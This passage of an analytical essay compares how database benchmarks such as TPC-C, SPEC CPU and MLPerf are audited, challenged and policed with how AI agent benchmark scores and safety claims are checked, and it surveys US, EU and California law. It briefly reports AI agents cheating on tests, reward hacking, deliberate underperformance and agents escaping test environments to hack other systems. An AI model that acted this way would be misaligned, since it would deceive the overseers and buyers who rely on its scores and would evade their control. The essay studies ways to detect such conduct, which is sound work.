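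Sample transcripts are available sooner. Someone other than the developer should choose them at random after the test, because a developer would be tempted to choose the best-looking ones. If an agent obtained 5% of its passes by cheating, a random sample of 60 passing transcripts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one case. If the rate were 0.2%, the chance would be about 11%. A small sample can reveal cheating that substantially inflates a score, but it would usually miss rare cases. The operator would also have to remove the sampled tasks from the private set and keep writing new ones.

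The danger of revealing harmful information is greatest for tests of hacking and biology, where a successful transcript might contain a working attack on real software or instructions for a dangerous experiment. This is a reason to withhold certain tasks, prompts and transcripts, but a developer can still publish the model version, the budget, and the number of runs and exclusions. STREAM shows that a developer can describe even a weapons-related test in some detail, with an example question that is safe to release.

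Trade secrets are a reasonable concern. Database vendors learned from each other's disclosures, but they accepted this because their rivals had to disclose too. An AI company that voluntarily published its best scaffold would help its competitors and get nothing in return, so requiring every company to disclose would be fairer than relying on volunteers.

The TPC's rules also let vendors keep their source code private. TTA published the test programs and settings, but nobody had to publish the source code of Goldilocks. Likewise, an AI company would not have to reveal its model's weights or training data. If it used a scaffold that customers can get, it would only have to publish the version number and settings. A private scaffold is harder to defend, because customers can neither inspect it nor use it to get the advertised performance.

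Developers may also want to withhold a model's written reasoning so that competitors can't train on it. They could publish only the agent's actions and the results. Reviewers could then still catch a cheat like o4-mini's, which was visible in its code, but they could miss contamination like GPT-5.2's, which showed in its reasoning. A developer could give an outside auditor confidential access to such material and publish the auditor's findings.

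## Who checks the result: audit, peer review and third-party testing

A developer that won't publish its transcripts can still let an outsider read them and report on what they contain. How much buyers can rely on that report depends on who the outsider is, when the check takes place, what the outsider can see and who pays. The TPC requires a certified auditor. SPEC trusts the tester but has a committee review the results it publishes. In MLPerf, a benchmark of AI hardware speed, competitors review each other's entries. AI companies have no common system and negotiate separately with each organisation they invite to test their models.

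### The TPC's certified auditors

The TPC recommended audits from the start and made them compulsory after the 1993 dispute over Oracle's discrete transactions. Oracle had argued that it followed the letter of the rules. The TPC (2024) now requires the auditor to certify that a result complies with both "the spirit and letter" of the benchmark.

The auditor does this before publication. For TPC-C, the TPC (2010) provides a long checklist, which covers six main jobs:

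1. Inspect the database. It must be large enough for the claimed speed, and every table must let users add and delete records.
2. Compare the programs with the transactions they are supposed to carry out, and check that the input is random. Between 0.9% and 1.1% of new orders, for example, must contain an item number that doesn't exist, so that the system has to undo them.
3. Confirm that the system passed the ACID tests.
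4. Check the measurement. The system must have reached a steady speed beforehand, and must do its routine work, such as saving records to disk, during the measured period.
5. Check that the simulated users behave like real ones, including the time they take to type and think.
6. Check the prices and the hardware. If the vendor says it disabled some processors, the auditor confirms that they did not contribute to the score.

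Many of these checks block a particular shortcut. A vendor that knew every order would succeed could skip preparing to undo one, and a vendor that delayed saving records until after the measurement would show a higher speed than it could sustain.

Under the policies, auditors should concentrate on the vendor's method rather than verify everything, and the vendor vouches for the information it supplies. Auditors may test any of that information, and they decide whether to visit the site. If the vendor has automated its tests and little has changed since an earlier audit, they can examine only the changes. A score far above earlier ones is a reason to look more closely. The TPC warns that an audit doesn't guarantee compliance. Oracle's 2013 report, for example, had to pass an audit, but its total price was still wrong by $30,000.

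Only individuals can become TPC auditors. Candidates normally take an open-book exam of at least 15 questions on each benchmark they want to audit, with a pass mark of 85%. They then work as apprentices until an experienced auditor endorses them. A panel of representatives from member companies interviews them, and the full council votes. The TPC can waive some of these steps for people who have audited its benchmarks before.

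The independence rules prohibit financial ties between the auditing firm and the vendor or any supplier of the tested parts. The firm cannot have sold performance advice for the benchmark it is auditing, and it cannot gain anything from the result except its fee. But the vendor chooses the auditor from the TPC's list, negotiates the fee and pays it directly.

An auditor therefore has a reason to please the vendor, but also a reason to avoid being too lenient, because a simple majority of the council, where the vendor's competitors have votes, can revoke an auditor's certification. The TPC also asks auditors to share their decisions with each other, which makes it harder for a vendor to shop around for a lenient auditor.

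If a vendor abandons a test, the auditor can't reveal any problems found in the audit unless the vendor agrees. The TPC "strongly encourages" vendors to agree but doesn't require it. Database buyers lose little, because a vendor that gives up has no score to advertise. But if an AI company abandoned an audit of a safety test, the public might need to know about that more than about any audit the company passed.

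For some benchmarks, the TPC allows a board to certify a result instead of an auditor. The board has at least three people who know the benchmark well, and it has ten business days to certify the result. A member whose own company ran the test must step aside. TPC-C and the other benchmarks in its class still require an auditor.

### SPEC's honest tester

SPEC CPU has no independent auditors. SPEC states in its rules that it assumes testers are honest and know the computer better than people with only indirect contact with it. A committee reviews results before they appear on SPEC's website. If a tester publishes a result elsewhere and a member demands the raw files, that member can also ask the committee to examine them. The tester can still keep the result off SPEC's site.

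Intel's Xalan optimisation went unnoticed under this system for about a year, because nothing in the published compiler options revealed it. SPEC's other safeguard, reproducibility, didn't help either. Anyone who bought the same server and compiler would have got the same inflated score. A TPC auditor might well have missed the optimisation too, because watching a test run doesn't show what a compiler does internally.

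The committee eventually caught it. Under the 2026 rules, a vendor that defends an optimisation must let SPEC review the source code, build scripts and test inputs of any program it uses as evidence. SPEC can also require a vendor to make an optimisation more general and rerun the test. These powers help only after someone suspects a problem.

### MLPerf and review by competitors

The consortium MLCommons manages MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models. *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (insideHPC, 2025) describes the training benchmark as peer-reviewed and open-source.

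Companies can enter two main divisions. The closed division is for like-for-like comparison, and Dell Technologies' *Measuring system performance* says entrants must meet accuracy targets and pass tests that check whether they followed the rules. In the open division for running models, Dell says, companies can use a different or retrained model and don't have to meet the accuracy limits. This lets them show results from unusual ideas without distorting the main comparison.

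MLCommons's rules set a fixed timetable for the review. Everyone submits code, scripts and result logs by the same deadline. Half an hour later, they all receive a summary of the results. They have the first week to file objections and the second to answer them and settle disputes. They correct their entries in the third week, and MLCommons publishes the results in the fourth. The two rounds on its 2022 calendar each took 26 days from submission to publication.

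Every company that submits has a seat and one vote on the review committee, and it may vote on its own entry. MLCommons calls this a "balance of interests" and considers it practical because competitors also sit on the committee. The committee tries to reach "grudging consensus" before voting. A chair with no entry in the round can break a tie, and if no chair is able and willing, a random number generator does. The committee can overlook mistakes that change performance by less than 2% in total, and a two-thirds majority can exclude a deceptive entry.

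Some entries also get an audit, with results due by the end of the first week. In the benchmark for running models, the auditor chooses tests or samples them at random, then reproduces the results with the submitter's help. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* adds that auditors may examine anything they find suspicious, even if it isn't on their list.

Competitors make good reviewers because they understand the technology and want to find each other's mistakes, but they have less reason to object to a practice that benefits all of them. For example, the makers of the phones that detected the Vellamo test had little to gain by complaining about each other. AI developers could likewise have little to gain by complaining about contamination, since it affects several of them.

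The committee's discussions and votes are also confidential, and a company can withdraw any result until the third week. A reader of the final list can't tell which entries drew objections or how many were withdrawn.

### What outside testers of AI models can see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) review in *Frontier AI Auditing* how outsiders tested leading AI models up to the end of 2025. Several of them work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Brundage's own AVERI, so they know current practice first-hand but also have an interest in seeing more of this work.

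They distinguish four kinds of access:

- **Black-box access** lets a tester send requests and read the answers, as a paying customer can.
- **Grey-box access** adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- **White-box access** includes the model's weights and all its internal numbers.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers other material, such as training data, source code, internal documents and versions of the model without safeguards.

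Most testers had only black-box access. The government institutes AISI and CAISI, along with METR and Apollo, sometimes got more access. But even in the pilots with the deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of, testers got only the model's written reasoning, some internal documents, versions of the model without safeguards and one staff interview. They had to accept the company's private assurances about some of what they could not see. Early access rarely began more than a few weeks before release, and sometimes only days before.

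Contracts between developers and testers are usually confidential, so outsiders often can't tell whether a tester was free to publish an unfavourable finding. Some arrangements are partly public:

| Tester | What it examined | Access | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Claude Opus 5.5 | Ten business days, five tasks | A summary that Anthropic could edit and METR approved |
| METR | Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work | Test results, and descriptions of the models' use and safeguards | METR's review of the report |
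| METR | OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Included private statements about OpenAI's future models | METR's own risk analysis |
| AISI and CAISI | OpenAI and Anthropic models before release | Deeper than usual in some cases | Some findings, including problems that the developers then fixed |
| Epoch AI | Released models | The same as a customer's | Its own scores, with its methods |

METR once read an unredacted safety document so that it could tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable. This is a good way to handle trade secrets and dangerous details. Google DeepMind, by contrast, often mentions outside testers without naming them, so outsiders can't ask them what they did.

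The clearest disagreements over numbers came from Epoch AI, which tested models after release and didn't need the developer's invitation. Its scores for o3 on FrontierMath and for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond were well below the developers' own. Testers with early access mostly look for dangerous abilities or tendencies instead of checking published figures, partly because companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify, so few of their results can directly contradict a developer's.

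An outside tester's lower score isn't necessarily the right one. Testers report that companies sometimes update a model during a test, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy. Strict request limits can also prevent testers from finishing. A TPC auditor can use the vendor's staff and equipment to sort out such problems, while an outside tester may not know they occurred.

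| | Who checks | When | What they can see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPC-C | A certified auditor | Before publication | The system, the staff and the test data | The vendor |
| SPEC CPU | A committee that includes competitors | Before publication on SPEC's site, or on request | The report and the raw files | Member companies, through their staff's time |
| MLPerf | Competitors, and sometimes an auditor | In the weeks between submission and publication | Code, scripts and logs | Submitters, through their staff's time |
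| AI models | Testers whom the developer invites, or anyone who can use the model | Shortly before release, or after it | Usually only the model's answers | Donors, governments and AI companies |

OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed the safety of each other's systems, which is closer to MLPerf's approach. But the exchange was voluntary, and neither company needed the other's approval to publish a score.

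### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine AI companies' safety and security claims at one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level indicates how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether it is favourable or not.

| Level | Length | Main access | Estimated cost | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box tests of several versions, written reasoning, some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
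| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, any decision or process | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

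The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the dates for the two highest levels assume large investments soon.

At AAL-1, the auditor studies one system and largely takes the company's word for how it works. The audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could miss abilities that appear only when skilled testers work harder to get the model's best performance, as well as anything the company chose to hide. METR had ten days with Opus 5.5, which is short even for an AAL-1 audit.

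At **AAL-2**, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It repeats a sample of the company's own tests, looks for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, and checks that it examined the same model customers use. These checks could catch a developer that published only its best runs or submitted a special version for ranking, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

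At AAL-3, the auditor can investigate anything in the company and monitors it continuously. This should reveal most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs. The auditor could also search the training data for a benchmark's tasks, which would give better evidence of contamination than OpenAI could get by questioning its rivals' models. The remaining risk is sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring.

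**AAL-4** is for situations in which the audited party might use every opportunity to cheat. Several independent teams would inspect computers, check encrypted records and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. A company choosing a coding agent does not need this level of auditing.

AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors have tried only AAL-1, so claims about what the higher levels would detect are predictions.

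These audits cover much more than a benchmark score. An auditor checking a coding score would need only a small part of AAL-2: confirming which model the developer tested, counting its runs, rerunning a random sample of tasks and reading the transcripts. This should cost far less than $1 million and would answer most of buyers' questions about a self-reported result.

### When the audited company pays

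Arthur Andersen's work for Enron shows how badly conflicts of interest can affect an audit. Andersen charged the energy company about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. It also had to audit work that it had helped to design. The TPC's ban on performance advice deals with part of this problem, but a vendor can still reward a cooperative auditor with more audits.

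Letting companies check themselves can be worse. Before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some of its employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in an internal survey, 39% said they felt "undue pressure" from management.

A tester that refuses payment can still depend on the company. METR took no money for its work on Opus 5.5, but it relies on Anthropic's goodwill for early access to the next model, so it may hesitate to publish something embarrassing. Government testers have more freedom, and AISI published its finding that all the models it tested had attempted to cheat. Paid testers can also publish unfavorable results. OpenAI commissioned most of the original FrontierMath questions from Epoch AI, and Epoch still published the lower score for o3.

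Insurers, regulators, large customers or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits instead of the company being audited. There is little evidence on how well any of these options works, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one yet, though they think insurers are promising because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. At AAL-3 and above, Brundage and colleagues would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

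For benchmark scores, who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays. A benchmark's operator could charge every developer a standard fee for the audit and assign the auditor at random. The auditor would then gain nothing by being lenient, because its next assignment wouldn't depend on the developer's approval.

### Too few auditors and too little time

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time testing the most advanced AI systems for safety. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million, but METR has about 21 to 50 employees and Apollo about 15 to 20.

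A rough calculation shows what a workforce of this size could do. If 12 developers each released four models a year, and an AAL-1 audit took five people six weeks, the 48 audits would need 1,440 person-weeks, or about 32 full-time auditors. If each audit took ten people 20 weeks, as an AAL-2 audit might, they would need more than 210 auditors. These staffing figures are invented, but they fit the view of Brundage and colleagues that the field could provide lower-level audits widely but not the highest-level ones.

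Clear run rules would also reduce the skill auditors need. A candidate can pass the TPC's exam by studying public documents, because the rules specify what makes a test valid. An auditor of agent scores currently has to decide whether a scaffold, a budget or an excluded task is acceptable. If a benchmark's rules settled those questions, many more people could do the routine checks, and the few experts could concentrate on contamination and reward hacking.

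Speed is a harder problem, because a 26-day wait like MLPerf's would be long for an AI company that wants to announce a model as soon as it's ready. The TPC saves time by letting auditors review only what has changed. An auditor of agent tests could do the same if the developer kept the same scaffold and test setup between releases.

A company could also publish a score first and have it checked later. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to disclose when a result is unverified, and anyone comparing verified and unverified results must point out the difference. Dell, for example, published a chart that highlighted the results MLPerf had verified and also included some that Dell had produced after the deadline. An AI company could announce a score as unverified on launch day and remove the label a month later, once the score had been verified.

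This works for capability scores, but safety claims have to be checked before anyone can get hurt. Even an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change a model's instructions, tools and filters after release. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and to withdraw it when those conditions change.

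### Correct audits of a poor test

An auditor can do everything right and still certify a misleading score. By 1998 every TPC-D result had to pass an audit, but the rules allowed materialized views, so auditors had no reason to reject results that relied on them. An auditor's signature may have made buyers trust these scores more.

An auditor of a SWE-bench Verified result could have confirmed that the developer ran all 500 problems, used the released model and reported a single attempt at each. Contamination and faulty tests would still have distorted the score.

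Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the ones a company prefers. This makes sense for a safety audit, where the aim is to find whatever could go wrong. It would be less useful for a leaderboard, because buyers can't compare two agents if their auditors used different tests.

For shared benchmarks, someone other than the auditor has to examine the test itself. MLPerf's schedule leaves time for this, since an advisory board normally approves each new benchmark about 20 weeks before companies submit results. MLCommons also tries to get opinions from people who won't be submitting results. Reviewers could examine agent benchmarks in a similar way, using the checklist that Zhu and colleagues developed and an automated attacker such as BenchJack. They would need to repeat the review, because after approval models can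 train on the tasks and website changes can break them.

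## Challenges, penalties and rules for advertising a score

An auditor can miss a fault that a rival later finds, and a vendor can exaggerate an accurate result. The TPC faced both problems soon after its first results appeared in 1990. Shanley writes that rival vendors began complaining at once, but the council had given them no way to act on what they read in each other's disclosure reports. During 1990 and 1991 the council created a procedure for challenging results, and in June 1991 it adopted fair use rules for advertising them.

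### How a rival challenges a TPC result

Every new TPC result goes through a review period. TPC's *Disclosure Requirements*, a summary of the rules for TPC-D, puts it at sixty days, while the current policies let each class of benchmark set its own length. If nobody objects in that time, the result becomes "Accepted". If a rival does object, the TPC follows these steps:

1. A member company sends a written complaint to the vendor and to the chair of the Technical Advisory Board, which consists of seven people elected from the member companies.
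2. The vendor has seven days to answer. If the answer satisfies the rival and the disclosure report needs no changes, the complaint ends there.
3. Otherwise the board decides whether the complaint has merit and, if so, hears both sides. It drops the complaint if the rival doesn't attend, and goes ahead without the vendor if the vendor doesn't.
4. If the board finds a fault, it recommends that the members call the result either non-compliant or an "insignificant deviation".
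5. The members vote, no later than their second general meeting after the complaint.
6. If they find the result non-compliant, the TPC normally removes it from its list, and the vendor must stop using it in marketing. For an insignificant deviation, the vendor has 30 days to publish an explanation of the fault and its effect on the score, or it loses the result too.

The usual threshold for losing a result is an error that changes the speed or the price-performance by 2%. If TTA's score of 101,552 orders per minute turned out to be 1,500 too high, TTA could keep the result and explain the error, but if it were 2,500 too high, TTA would lose the result. Some faults, such as a failed ACID test, a benchmark special, or a product that customers can't order, disqualify a result whatever their effect on the score.

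The procedure favours the vendor in some ways. Board members may vote on complaints about their own companies' results. The board usually meets every two months, so a final vote can come four months after the complaint, and the vendor may advertise the result in the meantime. But in urgent cases, the board and the TPC's steering committee can jointly remove a result immediately. The TPC also continues a review even if the vendor withdraws the result.

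Once the TPC has accepted a result, rivals can challenge it only over fraud, serious violations, prices or availability. The TPC says that old results matter little to buyers and that its own resources are limited. This rule would have made a case like Intel's Xalan optimisation harder to challenge. The TPC would already have accepted the result by the time anyone noticed the optimisation, so a rival would have had to argue that the violation was serious.

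### The fair use rules and Oracle's advertisement of 2009

By the spring of 1991, dozens of companies were running TPC tests, and several had built aggressive advertising campaigns around their results. People in the industry called the gap between the results and the advertisements "benchmarketing". The fair use rules required companies to stick to the facts, be open about whatever a reader needed to know, and protect the integrity of the results.

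The current version is more specific and requires an advertiser to date its claim and link to the official result. A reader who knows the subject but isn't an expert must be able to verify the claim from public information. Nobody can verify an estimate, so the TPC forbids advertising one. In the TPC's example, a vendor that claims an estimated 40,000 orders per minute breaks the rules even if it later measures 41,000, although the violation is more serious if it measures only 35,000.

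Oracle broke this rule in 2009. From 27 August, it ran an advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* claiming "Sun + Oracle is Faster". The advertisement compared a future system with IBM's published TPC-C result and promised to publish the figures on 14 October. TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation for Violations* (2009) says Oracle was penalized because it had no TPC result when it published the claim. CIO Australia's *Oracle fined by TPC over benchmarking claims* reports that IBM had complained and that the fine was $10,000. The TPC also told Oracle to stop running the advertisement.

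The fine was less than the $15,000 members paid in annual dues. In IT Market Strategy's *Oracle's TPC Assertions Don't Help Its Credibility* (2009), the analyst Merv Adrian called the fine trivial and noted that each advertisement had cost far more. The TPC's current policies allow no larger fine, and they allow fines above $2,000 only for members with another major fair use violation in the previous four years.

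The publicity may have hurt Oracle more than the fine. A TPC spokesman told eWeek that the council had fined companies before, including Oracle, but had never announced it (*Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad*, 2009). An anonymous commenter who attended database conferences promised to make sure his boss used the fine in negotiations with Oracle, in reply to a post by pickens on the technology site Slashdot (*Oracle Fined For Benchmark Claims*, 2009). One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but IBM's sales staff could now tell customers about the reprimand.

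Oracle filed its result on 3 November, and it beat IBM's by about 26%. Its claim had come true, but no reader could have checked it in August. Oracle then advertised that it had set the record with "eight times less hardware" than IBM. The size of that difference depends on what counts as hardware, as the published figures show. The figures for speed, cores and price come from Adrian's article, TPC's *Sun SPARC Enterprise T5440 Cluster with Oracle Database 11g* (2009) and a reader's comment under the article, which is also the source for the rack figures.

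| | Oracle and Sun, 2009 | IBM, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| New orders per minute | 7,646,486 | 6,085,166 |
| Racks of equipment | 9 | 76 |
| Processor cores | 384 | 64 |
| Orders per minute per core | About 19,900 | About 95,100 |
| Price per order per minute | $2.36 | $2.81 |

Oracle's system used about an eighth as many racks but had six times as many cores. The advertisement would have been useful to a buyer short of floor space, but it could have badly misled one whose software licence charged by the core, even though the TPC-C result was accurate.

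IBM later took a similar complaint outside the TPC, to the National Advertising Division (NAD), which is part of the US advertising industry's system of self-regulation. The NAD's *NAD Refers Advertising by Oracle to FTC* (2013) describes four Oracle campaigns that IBM challenged in 2012 and 2013. Each used a test of one Oracle configuration against one IBM configuration to suggest that Oracle's whole product line was better. The NAD objected to the generalisation. After the fourth campaign, which claimed "2.6x Better Performance", it concluded that Oracle was not making a good-faith effort to comply and referred the company to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

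### Databricks and Snowflake

On 2 November 2021 the data company Databricks announced a record on TPC-DS, the successor to the benchmarks that had replaced TPC-D. TPC's *Databricks SQL 8.3* (2021) lists the official, audited score as 32,941,245 on 100 terabytes of data, 2.2 times the previous record. But the press release, Datanami's *Databricks Lakehouse Takes the Lead in New Data Warehousing Benchmarks* (2021), also cited a separate study by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which had found Databricks 2.7 times as fast as its rival Snowflake and more than ten times cheaper.

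Snowflake's founders replied ten days later in *Industry Benchmarks and Competing with Integrity* (2021). They complained that the published figures for their product were not "transparent, audited, or reproducible", and gave their own figures for the benchmark's 99 queries.

| | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, as Databricks reported it | More than 7,500 seconds | $1,791 |
| Snowflake, in its own test | 3,760 seconds | $267 |
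| Databricks, in the run it submitted to the TPC | 3,527 seconds | $275 |

If Snowflake's figures are right, Databricks was about 6% faster at nearly the same price. Blocks and Files' *Snowflake rebuts DataBricks' Snowflake performance comparison as lacking integrity* drew much the same conclusion. The companies disagreed over price partly because Snowflake used the price of its Standard Edition, arguing that the test didn't need the Enterprise Edition.

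Snowflake's figures were not audited either. It reported the better of two runs, on data it had already loaded into its own system, so readers couldn't see how it had prepared the data. In its favour, any customer could repeat the test in about an hour for a few hundred dollars. The post ends by stating that its results are not comparable to published TPC-DS results. The TPC requires this disclaimer from anyone who uses a modified version of its benchmark, but Snowflake had already made the comparison earlier in the post.

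Databricks stood by its results in a reply quoted in Curated SQL's *Benchmarking Databricks vs Snowflake*. Cusack, who worked for a competitor of both companies, wrote in *And The Winner Of The Cloud Data Warehouse Benchmark War Is…Nobody* that the exchange did neither of them any credit. One useful result was that both companies changed their terms of service to permit published comparisons, giving up their own versions of the DeWitt clause.

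The quarrel continued in 2022, when Databricks claimed a 30-fold advantage in price-performance over Snowflake. BigDATAwire's *Databricks Claims 30x Advantage in the Lakehouse, But Does It Hold Water?* (2022) traced the claim to an unpublished TPC-DS test. In June 2026 Databricks compared its new engine, still in beta, with Snowflake's on TPC-H queries. It reported that on 100 gigabytes its engine took 13.2 seconds and Snowflake's took 22.5, and that Snowflake's failed to run on a terabyte. In response, Snowflake's *Why Real Workload Performance is the Metric that Matters* (2026) reports that Snowflake took 12.5 seconds on 100 gigabytes, and that on a terabyte it took 28.2 seconds and Databricks took 71. Snowflake chose the size of its own system and had to guess at Databricks' configuration, so its comparison is no more conclusive than Databricks'.

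In 2021 the TPC's procedures established how fast Databricks' product was, but didn't cover the comparison customers cared about most. An AI company's results table has the same weakness when the company tests its rivals' models itself, because it has little reason to look for the settings that suit those models best.

### Withdrawal, fines, delisting and notes

| Sanction | Example | What happens to the score | Main weakness |
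|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The TPC and a non-compliant result | It leaves the official list | Buyers may already have relied on it |
| Fine | The TPC and Oracle, 2009 | Nothing | The amount is small next to an advertising budget |
| Delisting | UL and four Huawei and Honor phones, 2018 | The product loses its ranking until the maker changes it | It matters only if buyers consult the ranking |
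| Note | SPEC and Intel's compiler, 2024 | It stays, with an explanation | People can quote the number without the note |

SPEC kept the affected results in its database "for historical reference", according to its note, which ServeTheHome reprints. There are good reasons for this mild sanction. Many of the results belonged to computer makers such as Dell and xFusion, which hadn't written the compiler. If SPEC had deleted the results, a buyer who already had a copy of one would have found no explanation of what was wrong with it.

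However, the inflated scores remain published, and tables that copy them will usually omit the note. SPEC has no corrected scores to offer because nobody reran the tests. For AI benchmarks, a note would work best in the data that other websites download, so that they receive it along with the score.

### Why vendors obey

The TPC's power comes from its trademark and its membership. A company that adapts a TPC benchmark must write "Derived from" before its name and may not use the official units, such as tpmC. Members must also obey the fair use rules. If a member doesn't pay a fine within 90 days, it loses voting rights and may lose results. Two-thirds of the members can expel it.

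The TPC has less control over non-members. It only "requests" that they follow the fair use rules. If they don't, it can ask for a correction, criticise them publicly or defend its trademark and copyright.

As with SPEC's raw files, rivals do most of the detective work, so the TPC can supervise large companies with a small staff.

These challenges, penalties and rules depend on vendors wanting official results. Snowflake's founders wrote in 2021 that the important database companies had largely stopped publishing them. Some still do. TPC's *Tencent Cloud Data Lake Compute* (2026), an audited result from August, gives a TPC-DS score about 20 times Databricks' 2021 record. But a vendor that doesn't need the TPC's approval can publish its own comparison, as Databricks and Snowflake have done.

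Most agent benchmarks give their makers even less control. Anyone can download SWE-bench Verified, run it with any scaffold and budget, and publish the score in a launch post. A rival that doubts the score has no board to complain to, and no outside body has the authority to withdraw it. When OpenAI decided the benchmark was no longer sound, it could only ask other developers to stop reporting scores on it.

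### Licences and leaderboards

Like the TPC, a benchmark's makers could register the benchmark's name as a trademark and license it on conditions. A developer could then call a score official only if it followed the run rules, published its settings and accepted challenges. This would help buyers tell official scores from others, but a developer could still truthfully write that its model solved 80% of the benchmark's tasks, because trademark law generally lets companies refer to other people's products by name.

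Makers of held-out tests are in a stronger position because developers can't produce a score without them. The operators of the Remote Labor Index, for instance, could require a developer to sign fair use rules before they grade its agent, and refuse to grade its next agent if the developer broke the rules. But developers might then move to a more permissive benchmark, and operators that depend on them for money or attention may not want to risk that. The TPC faced less of this risk because the main vendors owned it jointly and each wanted rules for the others.

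Leaderboard operators such as Arena and UL can remove an entry, but that doesn't change the advertisement that cites it. Meta's launch post for Llama 4 would still have given the experimental version's score even if LMArena had deleted that entry the same day.

An AI company can also challenge a rival's advertising without help from a benchmark's makers. It could go to the NAD, as IBM did, or use the Lanham Act, a US law that lets companies sue competitors over false advertising, but both routes require a company willing to complain.

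### What the law covers

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". It doesn't mention benchmarks, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, an AI company that had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. Workado agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. The FTC usually can't seek a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5, but it can if a company breaks an order like this one.

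The FTC's 2026 inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI appear to concern safety in general. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026), reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The reported subjects do not include benchmark scores, although the same law would cover them.

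The European Union's AI Act regulates testing more directly, but only testing for risk. Article 55 requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods and to document their attempts to make the models misbehave. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
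- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
- Under Article 93, it can require safety measures, restrict a model's sale or order its recall.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fines also apply to companies that give the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. A company that included a false test result in its reply could therefore be fined far more than the TPC has ever fined a company for advertising one. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, so these cases, too, would concern safety, not the accuracy of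 published scores.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk (safety chapter, Appendix 3.5). They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and a company may show that it complies with the EU's AI Act in other ways.

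California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to a fair use rule for safety claims. It bars developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how the developers manage that risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside involvement. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger companies.

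The three laws would treat the same company's statements quite differently:

| What the company does | FTC Act | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertises a coding score that its product can't reach | Could count as deceptive | No rule on advertising | Not covered, unless the score supports a claim about catastrophic risk |
| Falsely states that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon | Could count as deceptive | A fine is possible if it tells the Commission so in response to a request | Prohibited, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
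| Releases a model that no outsider has tested | Allowed, if it doesn't claim otherwise | Breaks the code if it signed and no exception applies | Allowed, but a large developer must disclose it |

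## Claims that an agent is safe

A regulator can punish a false safety claim only if someone can show that it is false. For claims about speed, the database industry made this possible with common rules, published records, audits and challenges. The argument for using the same safeguards on safety claims depends on five conditions, all of which were roughly true of database benchmarks:

- The seller wants a high score and tries hard to get one.
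- Rivals want to expose errors.
- The tested product is the one that customers get.
- The test can be public.
- The buyer bears the loss if the score is wrong.

The five conditions hold fairly well for capability claims but less well for safety claims.

| Condition | Claims about what an agent can do | Claims that an agent is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The seller wants a high score | Yes | No, if a high score means danger |
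| Rivals want to expose errors | Usually, and they can test a released model | Sometimes, but they often lack the access |
| The tested product is the one sold | Not always, but rules can require it | Testers also need versions that nobody sells |
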